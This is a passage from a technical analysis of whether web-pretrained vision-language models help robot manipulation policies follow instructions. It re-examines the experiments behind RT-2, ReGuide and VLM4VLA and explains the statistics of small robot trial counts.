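The Goal tasks are the exception because they share one scene with ten different instructions, so the robot can't tell from the picture which task to do. In the Object tasks it can, so a score of 96% there is almost no evidence that a policy understands the names of the objects. Fei and colleagues, however, found a large drop only on the Long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse on Goal. The policies differ, but any policy without an instruction should do badly on the Goal tasks unless small differences in the starting scenes reveal the task.

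Nonsense instructions have the same effect as empty ones. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements. It also reached for the usual spot when they removed the salad dressing, and grasped the alphabet soup when they put that there instead. These trials show that the failure happens, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often.

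Rewording an instruction is a much weaker control, since a policy that ignores language passes it. In Fei and colleagues' test, which described plates as "the flat surface used for holding food", OpenVLA-OFT's score fell only from 97.1% to 81.5%. Newer systems do well on the same rewordings. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2%, and the policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) solved 1,289 of 1,537 variants (84%), though *RoboSeed* warns that this doesn't demonstrate understanding of all language variations. Without a swap test, we can't tell how much of either score comes from understanding. π0's score fell from 94.2% to 61.0% in Fei and colleagues' test, which wouldn't happen if it ignored its instructions completely. It may be using the familiar sentences as labels for particular tasks, without understanding the words in them.

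These results show that starting from a web-trained VLM doesn't guarantee that a policy will use what the VLM learned about words. The policies tested were fine-tuned on a narrow set of simulated demonstrations, so the results don't show that π0.5 ignores language in people's kitchens, where its training paired similar scenes with many different instructions.

### Supplying the target from outside

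A low success rate after an instruction swap could still be a problem of movement if, for example, the robot can't stand a wine bottle on a plate. The experimenter can test this by telling the policy where the target is. If the policy then succeeds, it can make the movement, and its earlier failures came from choosing the wrong target.

MOO, which Stone, Xiao and colleagues built in 2023, lets researchers score the choice of object separately from the movement, because a VLM marks the target for a separate policy. A failure with the mark on the wrong object is a VLM error, and a failure with the mark on the right object is a policy error. Placing the marks by hand makes the chance of a correct choice close to 1, so the success rate then directly measures the policy's competence. If hand-placed marks raised success from 0.30 to 0.60, the VLM must have been choosing correctly about half the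 time (0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5).

Most current VLAs have never trained with such marks, so they may not respond to them. Zhang and colleagues found another way to supply the target, which leaves the policy's weights alone. Their method, ReGuide, works as follows:

1. A separate module identifies the object and destination in the instruction and locates them. In the main simulations, it reads the answers from the simulator.
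2. ReGuide adds up the movements the policy is about to make, to predict where the gripper is going.
3. If the gripper is heading for the wrong object, or isn't getting into a usable position, ReGuide moves it to a point near the right one. The point and the angle of the gripper come from the demonstrations.
4. The policy takes over again from there.

They tried it on 16 LIBERO tasks that each changed one thing about a training task: the destination, the object, the surroundings, or the use of an object the robot had never handled. Each policy made 50 attempts per task.

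| Policy | Ten unmodified tasks | 16 changed tasks | 16 changed tasks with ReGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% | 70.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 (from NVIDIA) | 94.6% | 13.0% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% | 94.5% |

On a real arm, π0.5's success rate on changed tasks went from 15% to 90%, over 100 trials. Without help, it succeeded in 7 of 60 attempts to carry a familiar object to a destination that was new for that object, and all seven successes involved a medicine bottle and a plate.

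These gains overstate the role of choice, because besides pointing out the target, ReGuide keeps correcting the robot's path after the policy takes over and can even finish lowering and releasing an object. Without that later help, π0.5 scored 84.6%. To check whether ReGuide was doing the grasping, Zhang and colleagues replaced the policy's movements after the handover with a fixed routine of descending and closing the gripper. Success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%, so the policy was contributing real skill.

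The cleanest evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which π0.5's gripper was moved to the named object once, at the start, with no further help. On eight changed tasks, the robot grasped the right object in 383 of 400 trials, compared with 258 when it started from the usual position. This supports the idea that the robot already had the grasping skill. But it completed the whole task in only 266 trials, up from 136. An instruction like "put the soup in the basket" involves a second target, and the robot was helped only with the first. In one unfamiliar kitchen, it went from never grasping the soup to grasping it every time, but still never got it into the basket. Developers scoring such tasks should record separately whether the robot goes for the right object, picks it up, takes it to the right place and puts it down properly.

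Moving the gripper also has side effects. On familiar tasks it made π0.5 slightly worse, with successful grasps in 362 of 400 trials instead of all 400, so the experiment may underestimate the policy's competence. More importantly, moving the gripper to the target does part of the robot's work for it. Zhang and colleagues count binding as correct only if the gripper gets close to the right object, so a policy that picked the right object but couldn't steer towards it in an unfamiliar kitchen would fail on binding. This could easily have happened in four of the eight tasks, where the surroundings changed but the instruction didn't. A mark in the image avoids the problem because the policy still has to make the whole movement.

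Like π0.7's image generator, the module that supplies the target may bring in its own web knowledge. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulator's answers with GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, and π0.5 still reached 87.5%. To trace the source of that behaviour, a developer would have to include the detector's training data in the comparison.

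### How many trials it takes

Real-robot trials are slow, so developers often run only a few dozen. Suppose one policy succeeds in 27 of 45 trials (60%) and another in 18 of 45 (40%). The margin of error on the difference, for a 95% interval, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{45} + \frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{45}} \approx 0.20.$$

The difference is therefore 20 points, give or take 20, so the data are just about compatible with no difference. If the true difference is 20 points, an experiment of this size will detect it only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes nearly 100 trials per policy. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many trials as this experiment used, or 180 per policy.

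The margin of error grows when the developer subtracts one loss from another, as in the comparison between letters and familiar objects. With 45 trials in each of the four groups and success rates around 50%, it is about 29 points.

Scoring the choice of object separately gives a much clearer answer from the same trials, because failed grasps no longer dilute the effect. In the example at the start of this section, web data raised the success rate from 0.30 to 0.54, a difference of 24 percentage points. With 45 trials per policy, the margin of error on that difference is 20 points. The language-following rate rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a difference of 40 points with a margin of error of 17.

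The TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute (2025) explains in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that overlapping error bars are a poor way to judge a difference. For 28 and 17 successes, again out of 45, the separate 95% intervals are about 48% to 76% and 24% to 52%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 4 to 44 percentage points, excludes zero.

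The order of the trials matters too. If a team tests one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in the light or a loose gripper can look like an effect of web data. Black and colleagues interleave their policies for this reason. The TRI LBM Team runs every policy in random order on one starting scene before moving on to the next, using an overlaid photograph to reset the scene each time. The person running the robot doesn't know which policy is in control. This blinding is especially valuable for scoring choices, since someone has to decide whether a hesitant arm was "going for" the funnel. A rule fixed in advance helps, such as counting the first object the gripper touches. Even with written questions for the evaluators, a second group of reviewers disagreed with 6% of the answers it checked, though with only 2% of the success labels.

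Using the same starting scenes for both policies also allows a more sensitive test. The exact McNemar test, which Zhang and colleagues use, counts only the scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed. In the earlier example of 27 and 18 successes, suppose the better policy alone succeeded in 9 scenes and the worse policy alone in none. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the policies were equally good, is then 0.004. A split of 15 to 6 gives the same totals but a p-value of 0.08.

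Developers who test several training mixtures need to allow for the number of comparisons. Five policies make ten pairs. If none of the policies really differed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten pairs has to reach the 0.5% level. The TRI LBM Team applies it to the pairs within each task, but not across tasks. The correction widens the margin from 20 points to about 29 in the example with 45 trials. A developer who mainly wants to know the effect of web data can avoid most of this increase by specifying that one comparison, and the score it will use, before the trials begin.

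More trials can't remove the uncertainty that comes from training. Two policies trained on identical data can differ because of their random starting weights or the order of the examples, and the TRI LBM Team notes that its intervals apply only to the particular trained policies it tested. If a developer trains one policy with web data and one without, even a thousand trials of each can't establish how much of the difference between them comes from the data. The developer has to train each version more than once to estimate that.

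## A worked case: what RT-2's comparisons show about web pretraining

When Google DeepMind announced RT-2 in July 2023, Brohan and colleagues supported the claim about web data with two kinds of experiment. They compared RT-2 with policies that don't use a VLM, on instructions about symbols, simple reasoning and people. They also trained RT-2 with and without web data, but tested those versions only on unfamiliar objects and scenes. The claim about letters needs symbol-test results for RT-2 trained without web data, which they didn't report.

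### The scores as counts

For the tests of symbols, reasoning and people, the team ran each of 38 instructions five times per policy, with the four policies taking turns under the same conditions. Two policies were versions of RT-2, one built on PaLI-X with 55 billion parameters and the other on PaLM-E with 12 billion. The third was RT-1, and the fourth used VC-1, which *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (2023) presents as a pretrained vision network for robots and similar systems. The average success rate was 60% for the PaLI-X version of RT-2, 40% for the PaLM-E version, 17% for RT-1 and 11% for the VC-1 policy.

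Percentages from 15 or 20 trials look more precise than they are. These are the numbers of successes that the published percentages imply:

| Test | Trials | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) | RT-1 | VC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols: X, 3, Y | 15 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Symbols: tree, duck, apple, matching card | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Symbols: dog, heart, star | 15 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers and arithmetic | 20 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
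| Logos | 25 | 13 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Nutrition | 25 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Colours and other languages | 40 | 23 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Celebrities | 15 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| People by appearance | 15 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 190 | 109 | 76 | 34 | 22 |

The published averages weight the symbols, reasoning and people categories equally, although reasoning accounts for 110 of the 190 trials. Weighting every trial equally makes little difference (57%, 40%, 18% and 12%).

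The overall gap is too large to be luck. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 beat RT-1 by 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9 points. That margin is optimistic because it treats the five runs of each instruction as independent. But even if all five always ended the same way, leaving effectively 38 trials, the margin would be about 20 points, or half the gap.

The evidence from individual rows varies much more in strength. On the symbols X, 3 and Y, the PaLI-X version succeeded in 14 of 15 trials and RT-1 in 4. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success counts, gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for this difference. On nutrition, with instructions such as "pick up a salty snack", the PaLI-X version succeeded in 12 of 25 trials and RT-1 in 8. This 16-point difference has a margin of error of 27 points, so it is weak evidence that RT-2 got its knowledge of snacks from the web.

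Brohan and colleagues report only success rates for these tests, not how often the robot chose the right target. If the X, the 3 and the Y lay on the table together, a robot that always delivered the can to a random symbol would succeed in about 5 of 15 trials. RT-1 succeeded in 4, which looks like guessing. But it failed all 25 logo trials, and a robot that guessed among the three logos and always completed the movement would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of doing that. RT-1 must have had another problem, such as a strong preference for the wrong target or trouble with the movement.

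RT-2 may have gained some of its lead in these rows by recognising the object it had to move. Every logo instruction involves a cup, and every number instruction involves a banana. Brohan and colleagues class the banana and a green cup as unseen objects in their other tests. Recognising these objects could well depend on web knowledge too, but not on knowledge of logos or arithmetic.

The symbol tests are cleaner because they use a Coke can and an apple, which the robots had handled many times. The movement was familiar too. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) lists the 744 instructions behind the robot data, and 337 of them have the form "move object near object". The test instruction "move coke can near X" changes only the destination.

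However, the two versions of RT-2 performed very differently on instructions involving symbols. On the seven instructions that involve pictures or matching cards, the PaLI-X version succeeded in 26 of 35 trials and the PaLM-E version in 7, not much better than RT-1's 4 or VC-1's 5. So a policy built on a web-trained VLM can still do badly at recognising a picture of a duck, or at acting on what it recognises.

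Part of the difference could come from training to read text in images. *PaLI-X* (2023) describes running text-recognition software on web images and training the vision network to predict which words appeared in them. This clearly helps with an X or a 3, and it means the "web data" here included more than images with captions. But the gap between the two versions is widest for the dog, heart and star, which contain no text. Model size is a better candidate explanation for those, since PaLI-X's vision network has 22 billion parameters and PaLM-E's has 4 billion.

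### What the baselines leave open

RT-1 is a useful baseline because it learned from the same demonstrations, including any letters on the packaging. It also performs familiar tasks as well as RT-2 does, with a success rate of 92% against 91% and 93%. Subtracting the difference on familiar tasks from the difference on the new instructions, for the PaLI-X version, gives

$$(60-17) - (91-92) = 44.$$

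RT-2's lead therefore doesn't come from being a better robot policy in general. However, all three policies score close to 100% on the familiar tasks, which may be too easy to reveal a difference.

But RT-1 differs from RT-2 in much more than web pretraining. RT-1 has 35 million parameters, and the larger version of RT-2 is more than 1,500 times that size. Size matters even among small policies. When Brohan and colleagues made RT-1 about 40% smaller in the RT-1 paper, its success on new combinations of familiar objects and skills fell from 76% to 62%. The two policies also have different architectures, and RT-2 trained on web data alongside the demonstrations.

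At least one difference favours RT-1, which receives the last six camera images while RT-2 receives only the current one. Image history has nothing to do with web pretraining, but it can affect scores substantially. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) retrained RT-2 on data from several kinds of robot, and adding a short image history to a 5-billion-parameter version raised its score on RT-2's generalisation tests from 30% to 52%.

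RT-1 also uses web data. Its vision network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A pretrained language network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each instruction into a list of 512 numbers. Cer, Yang and colleagues trained it on text from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums (*Universal Sentence Encoder*, 2018). RT-1 therefore has some knowledge of web images and web text, but it lacks the large-scale training on images and text together that would connect the word "duck" to a drawing of one.

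These pretrained parts contribute a good deal. The RT-1 team retrained the policy without the ImageNet weights:

| RT-1 | Familiar tasks | New combinations | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ImageNet weights | 97% | 76% | 59% |
| Without them | 84% | 43% | 41% |

The sentence encoder stayed in place throughout, so even the weaker version still had web text behind it.

RT-1 already benefits from some web data, so its score isn't $S(0,1)$, the score with demonstrations and no web data. The gap between RT-2 and RT-1 shows what a developer gains by using a large VLM instead of small vision and language networks that were pretrained separately. As an estimate of the web's total contribution, this gap is too low because it leaves out what RT-1 already gets from the web, and too high because some of it comes from size and architecture. These data are not enough to tell which error is larger.

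The language encoder also confounds one of the tests. In the row on colours and other languages, five of the eight instructions are partly or wholly in Spanish, German or French, such as "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" (move the apple to the green cup). Cer and colleagues designed RT-1's encoder for English, so RT-1 might have done much better with a multilingual encoder and no new images. The team reports one score for the row, so readers can't separate the results for colours from those for languages.

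VC-1 is a weaker baseline. It has no language component, so the RT-2 team added the same sentence encoder and an RT-1-style network to produce the actions. The resulting policy managed only 63% on familiar tasks. It trails the PaLI-X version by 49 points on the new instructions, but by 28 points on the familiar ones too, which leaves

$$(60-11) - (91-63) = 21.$$

More than half of its deficit appears on tasks that require no new knowledge.

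In Brohan and colleagues' earlier tests, MOO, which uses a VLM only to mark the target, beat VC-1 on familiar tasks (75% to 63%) and on unseen objects, backgrounds and environments (35% to 10% on average). They nonetheless call RT-1 and VC-1 the top two baselines from those tests.

Leaving MOO out of the symbol tests was a missed opportunity, because MOO combines a VLM's knowledge with a small policy. On the easier unseen objects, such as pears and Oreos, RT-1 succeeded in 31% of trials, MOO in 58% and the PaLI-X version of RT-2 in 70%. MOO closed more than two thirds of the gap between RT-1 and RT-2 without a giant network controlling the arm. A similar result on symbols would have been good evidence that recognition, rather than size, made the difference. MOO's VLM might not have handled "near the sum of two plus one", but it could have been tested on finding a heart or a star.

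In simulation, a 3-billion-parameter version of RT-2 scored 90% on Language-Table, the block-pushing environment, compared with 77% for the best baseline and 74% for RT-1. This result adds little to the case for web data, because that version also trained on extra prediction tasks drawn from the robot data.

### What the training ablation shows

The ablation avoids most of these problems because it keeps RT-2's architecture fixed. The team trained the PaLI-X version in three ways (from scratch, by fine-tuning and by co-training) and tested each policy in six settings. These settings include hard objects, such as toys, an egg separator and a wrist watch, as well as an easy environment (a kitchen sink) and a hard one (an office desk).

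| Parameters and training | Objects, easy | Objects, hard | Backgrounds, easy | Backgrounds, hard | Environments, easy | Environments, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5B, from scratch | 0% | 10% | 46% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5B, fine-tuned | 24% | 38% | 79% | 50% | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| 5B, co-trained | 60% | 38% | 67% | 29% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| 55B, fine-tuned | 60% | 62% | 75% | 38% | 57% | 19% | 52% |
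| 55B, co-trained | 70% | 62% | 96% | 48% | 63% | 35% | 63% |

(The last average comes to 62.3%, and the paper prints it as 63% here and 62% elsewhere.)

At 5 billion parameters, web pretraining raises the average from 9% to 42%, with improvements in every column. Network size alone cannot explain why RT-2 generalises better than RT-1, because without web pretraining the bigger network did much worse than RT-1, which averaged 32% on the same tests.

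That comparison also shows why 33 points is a generous estimate. A 5-billion-parameter network with random initial weights is poorly suited to a dataset of 130,000 episodes, and a developer without a VLM would choose a smaller one. The fine-tuned 5B policy beats RT-1 by only 10 points, although RT-1 also has some pretrained parts. Because the 5B network did so badly when trained from scratch, the team decided not to try this with the 55B one.

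Brohan and colleagues were mainly interested in generalisation, so they left familiar tasks out of the ablation. As a result, the ablation doesn't show directly whether the from-scratch policy had learned even to pick up a can.

The easy backgrounds can serve as a rough substitute, because nearly all of those instructions ask the robot to pick up a familiar object. The from-scratch policy scored 46% there, about 58% of the fine-tuned policy's 79%. If the from-scratch policy were only worse overall, the same ratio should hold for unseen objects, and it would score about 14% on the easy ones and 22% on the hard ones. It actually scored 0% and 10%. This suggests that web pretraining helped with unfamiliar objects in particular, beyond making the policy better overall.

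Near the kitchen sink, however, the from-scratch policy scored 0%, even though the instructions there include "pick coke can" and "pick apple". It had practised with both objects but failed in the new surroundings. Much of what pretraining provides here must be the ability to recognise a can against a different background, which is valuable but very different from knowing what a heart or a search engine is.

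The evidence for co-training is less clear. At 5 billion parameters, it raises average success by only 2 points over fine-tuning alone, from 42% to 44%. The whole gain comes from the easy unseen objects, where success rose from 24% to 60%. Without that category, fine-tuning alone leads by 45% to 40%. The 24% and 60% are consistent with 12 and 30 successes in 50 trials per policy, which would make the difference 36 points with a margin of error of 18, so it is probably real. But on the hard backgrounds, co-training lowered success from 50% to 29%.

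At 55 billion parameters, co-training looks better than fine-tuning, improving five of the six columns, leaving the other unchanged and raising the average by about 10 points. Protection against forgetting could explain this, but not why the smaller model got worse on backgrounds. Training time may also affect the results. The paper gives the number of training steps only for the co-trained models, and if the fine-tuned models trained for as many steps, they saw about twice as many robot examples.

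The later experiments in *Open X-Embodiment* further weaken the case for co-training. On the same kinds of test, a 5B model scored 47% after fine-tuning, 52% after co-training and 1% when trained from scratch. The paper treats the first two scores as similar, notes that this contradicts the earlier finding and suggests that more varied robot data made the web data less necessary. It also tests "emergent skills", but these come from another robot's demonstrations, unlike the symbols and logos in the RT-2 paper.

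RT-2's ablation compares versions of the model with and without web pretraining, but mostly on tasks that involve picking things up. None of its tests involves letters, logos, sums or celebrities, so it leaves out the tests that made RT-2 famous.

### Does PaLM-E's training explain its arithmetic?

Although the PaLM-E version did worse overall, it scored 35% on the number instructions (7 successes in 20), against 25% (5 in 20) for the PaLI-X version. Brohan and colleagues think PaLM-E's pretraining mixture made it better at calculation than the "mostly visually pre-trained" PaLI-X. But if the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear nearly three times out of four, so the difference may be due to chance.

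Only half of those trials require arithmetic. Two of the four instructions use the phrases "the sum of two plus one" and "the answer of three times two". In the other two, the robot has to move the banana to the 2 or to the smallest number. The paper doesn't report results for the two kinds of instruction separately.

A better argument for the explanation is that PaLM-E did well on numbers despite being worse with symbols. It trailed by 27 points on X, 3 and Y but led by 10 on the number instructions. The margin of error on that 37-point swing is 39 points, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

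The description of PaLI-X is also misleading. PaLI-X's language component has 32 billion of the model's 55 billion parameters, and *PaLI-X* states that this component started from a model pretrained on text. *PaLM-E* (2023) describes a model that combines the language model PaLM with training on robot and general image-text data, so the pretraining mixtures do differ. But the models also differ in size and architecture, and the PaLM-E version of RT-2 trained on about four times as many robot examples. With only two models, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the mixture.

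A developer could check by showing both original VLMs a picture of the numbered cards and asking which card shows the sum of two plus one. If both answered correctly, a difference in arithmetic knowledge wouldn't explain the result.

The team trained the PaLM-E version of RT-2 for a few hundred more steps on examples with a written plan before each action. Given "I'm hungry", for instance, this variant writes a plan to pick up a chocolate bar and then produces the movement. An evaluator could score the plan and the movement separately, and so distinguish a reasoning error, such as a wrong sum, from a movement error, such as dropping a banana. The paper presents only selected examples from this variant, including the choice of a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for a tired person, and gives no success rates.

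### No new movements

Brohan and colleagues also report that the web data gave the robot no new motions. The failures they list include tool use, as well as trouble with towels and handles. This is unsurprising given the skills in the robot data. Apart from a few additions such as opening a jar and pulling a napkin from a dispenser, the robots picked things up, moved them, stood them upright, knocked them over, and opened or closed drawers.

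The pen that rolled off the table comes from a different experiment, which used the 3-billion-parameter model and a robot that had only ever pushed blocks. The same robot also went to a banana when told to, but pushed it far from its centre of mass and couldn't control it. These are the paper's clearest examples of web knowledge exceeding physical skill, but it gives no count of how often this happened.

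The failure to grasp the handle is more interesting. A gripper that can close on a can could presumably close on a handle, so the movement isn't very new. A VLM with RT-2's training can probably also find a mug's handle in a picture. But the demonstrations seem to lack episodes that link the two, where the instruction named a part and the operator grasped it there. If so, web knowledge of an object's parts doesn't automatically guide the gripper, even when the policy has both the concept and roughly the right movement.

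The negative claim also goes further than the evidence. The failures show that web data and these demonstrations together weren't enough for towel folding. Testing whether web data helps with new movements at all would have required comparing policies with and without it on such movements. Some tests came close, since seven of the 31 office-desk instructions were to push an object to one side or point at it, and neither is among the listed skills. The co-trained 55B model scored 35% in that environment, but the paper doesn't give its score on those seven.

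### The run that would have settled more

The paper shows that, with the same demonstrations, a policy built on a large VLM can follow instructions about symbols that RT-1 can't, but does no better on familiar tasks. It also shows that RT-2's architecture needs pretrained weights to work well in unfamiliar scenes. These results make it likely that RT-2 learned to recognize letters and hearts from web pretraining. The demonstrations weren't enough to teach the symbols to RT-1, a small policy, and the from-scratch run shows that more parameters don't make up for missing pretraining. It remains possible that a larger policy with better vision and language networks, but no joint training on images and text, could have learned the symbols too.

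The most useful missing experiment would have needed little extra work, because the team had already trained the three 5B policies and the fine-tuned 55B policy. Testing each of them on the ten symbol instructions, five times each, and on 50 familiar tasks would have taken 400 trials, and the project ran about 6,000. If the fine-tuned 5B policy had gone to the correct symbol while the from-scratch policy handled familiar cans but chose symbols at random, the case for web pretraining would have been hard to dispute. Testing the fine-tuned 55B policy would have shown whether it could still follow symbol instructions without co-training.

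The from-scratch policy may well have failed with familiar cans too, which would have made its score on symbols uninformative. The team would then have needed a smaller network that could learn the familiar tasks without a VLM. They already had a close candidate in RT-1 without its ImageNet weights, which still performed 84% of familiar tasks.

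## Removing or replacing the pretrained model

Training RT-2 from scratch showed that its policy needed pretrained weights, but Brohan and colleagues ran this comparison with only one VLM and never tested it on letters or symbols. In 2026, several teams repeated the comparison in simulation with other models and again found large drops in performance without pretraining. Pretraining clearly helps a robot learn to act, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether it supplies particular concepts, because their tests mostly use objects and words that the demonstrations already contain.

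### What each replacement isolates

An experimenter can replace the pretrained VLM with several things besides random weights.

| Change to the policy | What it takes away | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | All web pretraining | Visual features, English and ease of training disappear together |
| A weaker or stronger VLM | Some of the web knowledge | Size and architecture usually change too |
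| Vision pretrained on images only, with a separate text encoder | Web training that pairs pictures with words | The two halves may still be easy to connect |
| Language model pretrained on text only, with random vision weights | All visual pretraining | The policy has to learn to see from robot data |
| One pretrained part frozen | Robot training's effect on that part | No web data is missing |

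Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones gives an estimate of $S(0,1)$, the score with demonstrations and no web data. Replacing them with image-only pretrained weights is more informative about concepts, because the policy keeps good visual features but was never trained on a captioned picture of a funnel. Freezing a part of the model instead tests whether that part works for control exactly as web training left it.

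### Starting from random weights

*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the ReGuide team) is the largest of these studies. It turns 24 VLM variants into robot policies using the same method. A single learnable token is added after the image and the instruction, and a small network converts the VLM's output at that token into a chunk of movements. The new parts make up less than 1% of the parameters, so differences between policies should come mainly from the VLM. Each policy receives one camera image and no readings from the robot's joints.

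The policies were tested in three simulators. In CALVIN, the demonstrations cover three versions of a tabletop scene and the test uses a fourth, which differs mainly in its colours. The robot gets up to five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. In Simpler-Bridge, the policies train on real demonstrations and are tested on simulated versions of four tasks, involving a carrot, an eggplant, a spoon and a cube. The third test is LIBERO's group of long tasks.

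Zhang and colleagues trained three of the models from scratch, on CALVIN and Simpler-Bridge only:

| Backbone | CALVIN, pretrained | CALVIN, from scratch | Simpler-Bridge, pretrained | Simpler-Bridge, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

The losses are 2.3 to 2.5 tasks per sequence on CALVIN and 29 to 41 points on Simpler-Bridge. The CALVIN figures look more dramatic than they are, because a sequence ends at the first failure. If the robot completes each task with probability $q$, independently of the others, the expected score is

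$$q + q^2 + q^3 + q^4 + q^5.$$

A score of 3.86 corresponds to $q \approx 0.92$, which matches this policy's 92% success rate on the first task. A score of 1.38 corresponds to $q \approx 0.60$. By this rough calculation, the from-scratch policies would still complete between 54% and 67% of single tasks in a scene with unfamiliar colours.

Other teams found similar gaps. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 4B with and without its pretrained weights. Training from scratch lowered scores by 22 to 29 points on three benchmarks, whether the model used a simple action network or a larger action expert. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on several benchmarks at once. Starting from random weights lowered its score from 97.8% to 77.5% on LIBERO and from 57.3% to 28.8% on RoboCasa, a set of household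 tasks for a simulated humanoid.

What a model trained "from scratch" lacks needs checking in each paper. *Qwen-VLA* reports that a policy scored 76.9% on tests with new colours, objects, positions, backgrounds and instructions, and that the same architecture trained "from scratch" scored 40.7 points lower. The second policy was trained without the Qwen-VLA-Base model, whose pretraining included robot actions, so the 40.7-point difference can't be attributed to web data alone.

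### Why a large gap doesn't prove that concepts transferred

The LIBERO results are the easiest to interpret. Lin, Huang and colleagues' from-scratch policies started with random weights, and so with no knowledge of English or of objects such as moka pots, yet they completed 67% to 69% of the long LIBERO tasks. They must have learned what they needed from the demonstrations, though they may not have needed to learn what the instructions meant, since the scene often reveals the task. The pretrained policies completed about 92%. The tasks and objects were the same as in training, so pretraining must have added the extra 23 to 26 points in some way other than supplying a web concept that the demonstrations lacked.

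Pretraining may help by making the network easier to train, since a recipe designed for fine-tuning may suit random weights badly. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the fine-tuning settings for their from-scratch runs. They had tested a range of learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, but only on pretrained models. The pretrained policies performed about the same across these rates, but a randomly initialised one might well do better with a higher rate or longer training. The from-scratch scores therefore may not be the best that the architecture can do without web data.

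Training conditions also matter. Ye and colleagues increased the number of examples per training step from 64 to 1,024 and kept everything else the same, including the pretrained VLM. The score on Simpler-Bridge rose from 35% to 70%. That gain, with no change in web data, is about as large as many of the gaps between pretrained and random weights.

The second result comes from *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies to predict features of future camera images as well as movements. A separate frozen network supplied those features. A policy whose own backbone started from random weights scored 71% on LIBERO when the feature network was pretrained and 84% when it had random weights. The 13-point gain therefore came from a change that, if anything, removed web knowledge.

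The other possibility is better visual features. RT-2's from-scratch policy also seemed to lack these when it failed with familiar objects near the kitchen sink. They would be especially useful in CALVIN, where the colours change between training and testing.

Randomising the weights of a large VLM can lower performance on familiar tasks by 20 points or more, judging by LIBERO. Evidence of concept transfer therefore requires a larger drop on unseen concepts than on familiar tasks. None of these from-scratch comparisons measures the drop on unseen concepts.

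### Swapping one VLM for another

If web knowledge drives a policy's performance, better VLMs should make better policies. Zhang and colleagues found that this holds on CALVIN but not in the other two simulators. These are six of their nine unmodified VLMs:

| Backbone | CALVIN | Simpler-Bridge | LIBERO, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 (1.7B) | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
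| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |

KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on CALVIN and first on Simpler-Bridge. The two smallest models did best on LIBERO.

The lack of correlation on Simpler-Bridge calls for some caution. Each score comes from 96 trials, so the margin of error on a difference between two models is about 10 points, even after allowing for the very different difficulty of the four tasks. All nine models lie within 16 points of one another, so chance must account for much of the ranking and could easily hide a modest correlation. The measure of general ability is also inconsistent, because the Qwen models get an average over many question-answering benchmarks, while PaliGemma and KosMos-2 get an approximation from their own specialised tasks.

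Ye and colleagues reached a more encouraging conclusion about stronger VLMs. They kept the recipe fixed and changed the starting weights:

| Starting weights | LIBERO | Simpler-Bridge | RoboTwin (two-armed tasks) | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 24.8% | 65.6% | 28.8% |
| Florence-2 | 93.2% | 53.4% | 77.8% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5% | 65.6% | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.8% | 70.2% | 88.7% | 57.3% |
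| Qwen3.5 | 98.2% | 71.3% | 88.3% | 56.1% |

The largest gain between pretrained models comes from replacing Florence-2, an older model with under a billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-VL. Size could explain much of that gain, since using the 4B version of Qwen3-VL instead of the 2B version raised the Simpler-Bridge score from 52% to 70% in the same study. The later gains are small. Ye and colleagues also report 65.2% elsewhere for what appears to be the same Qwen3-VL policy on Simpler-Bridge, which would put it level with Qwen2.5-VL.

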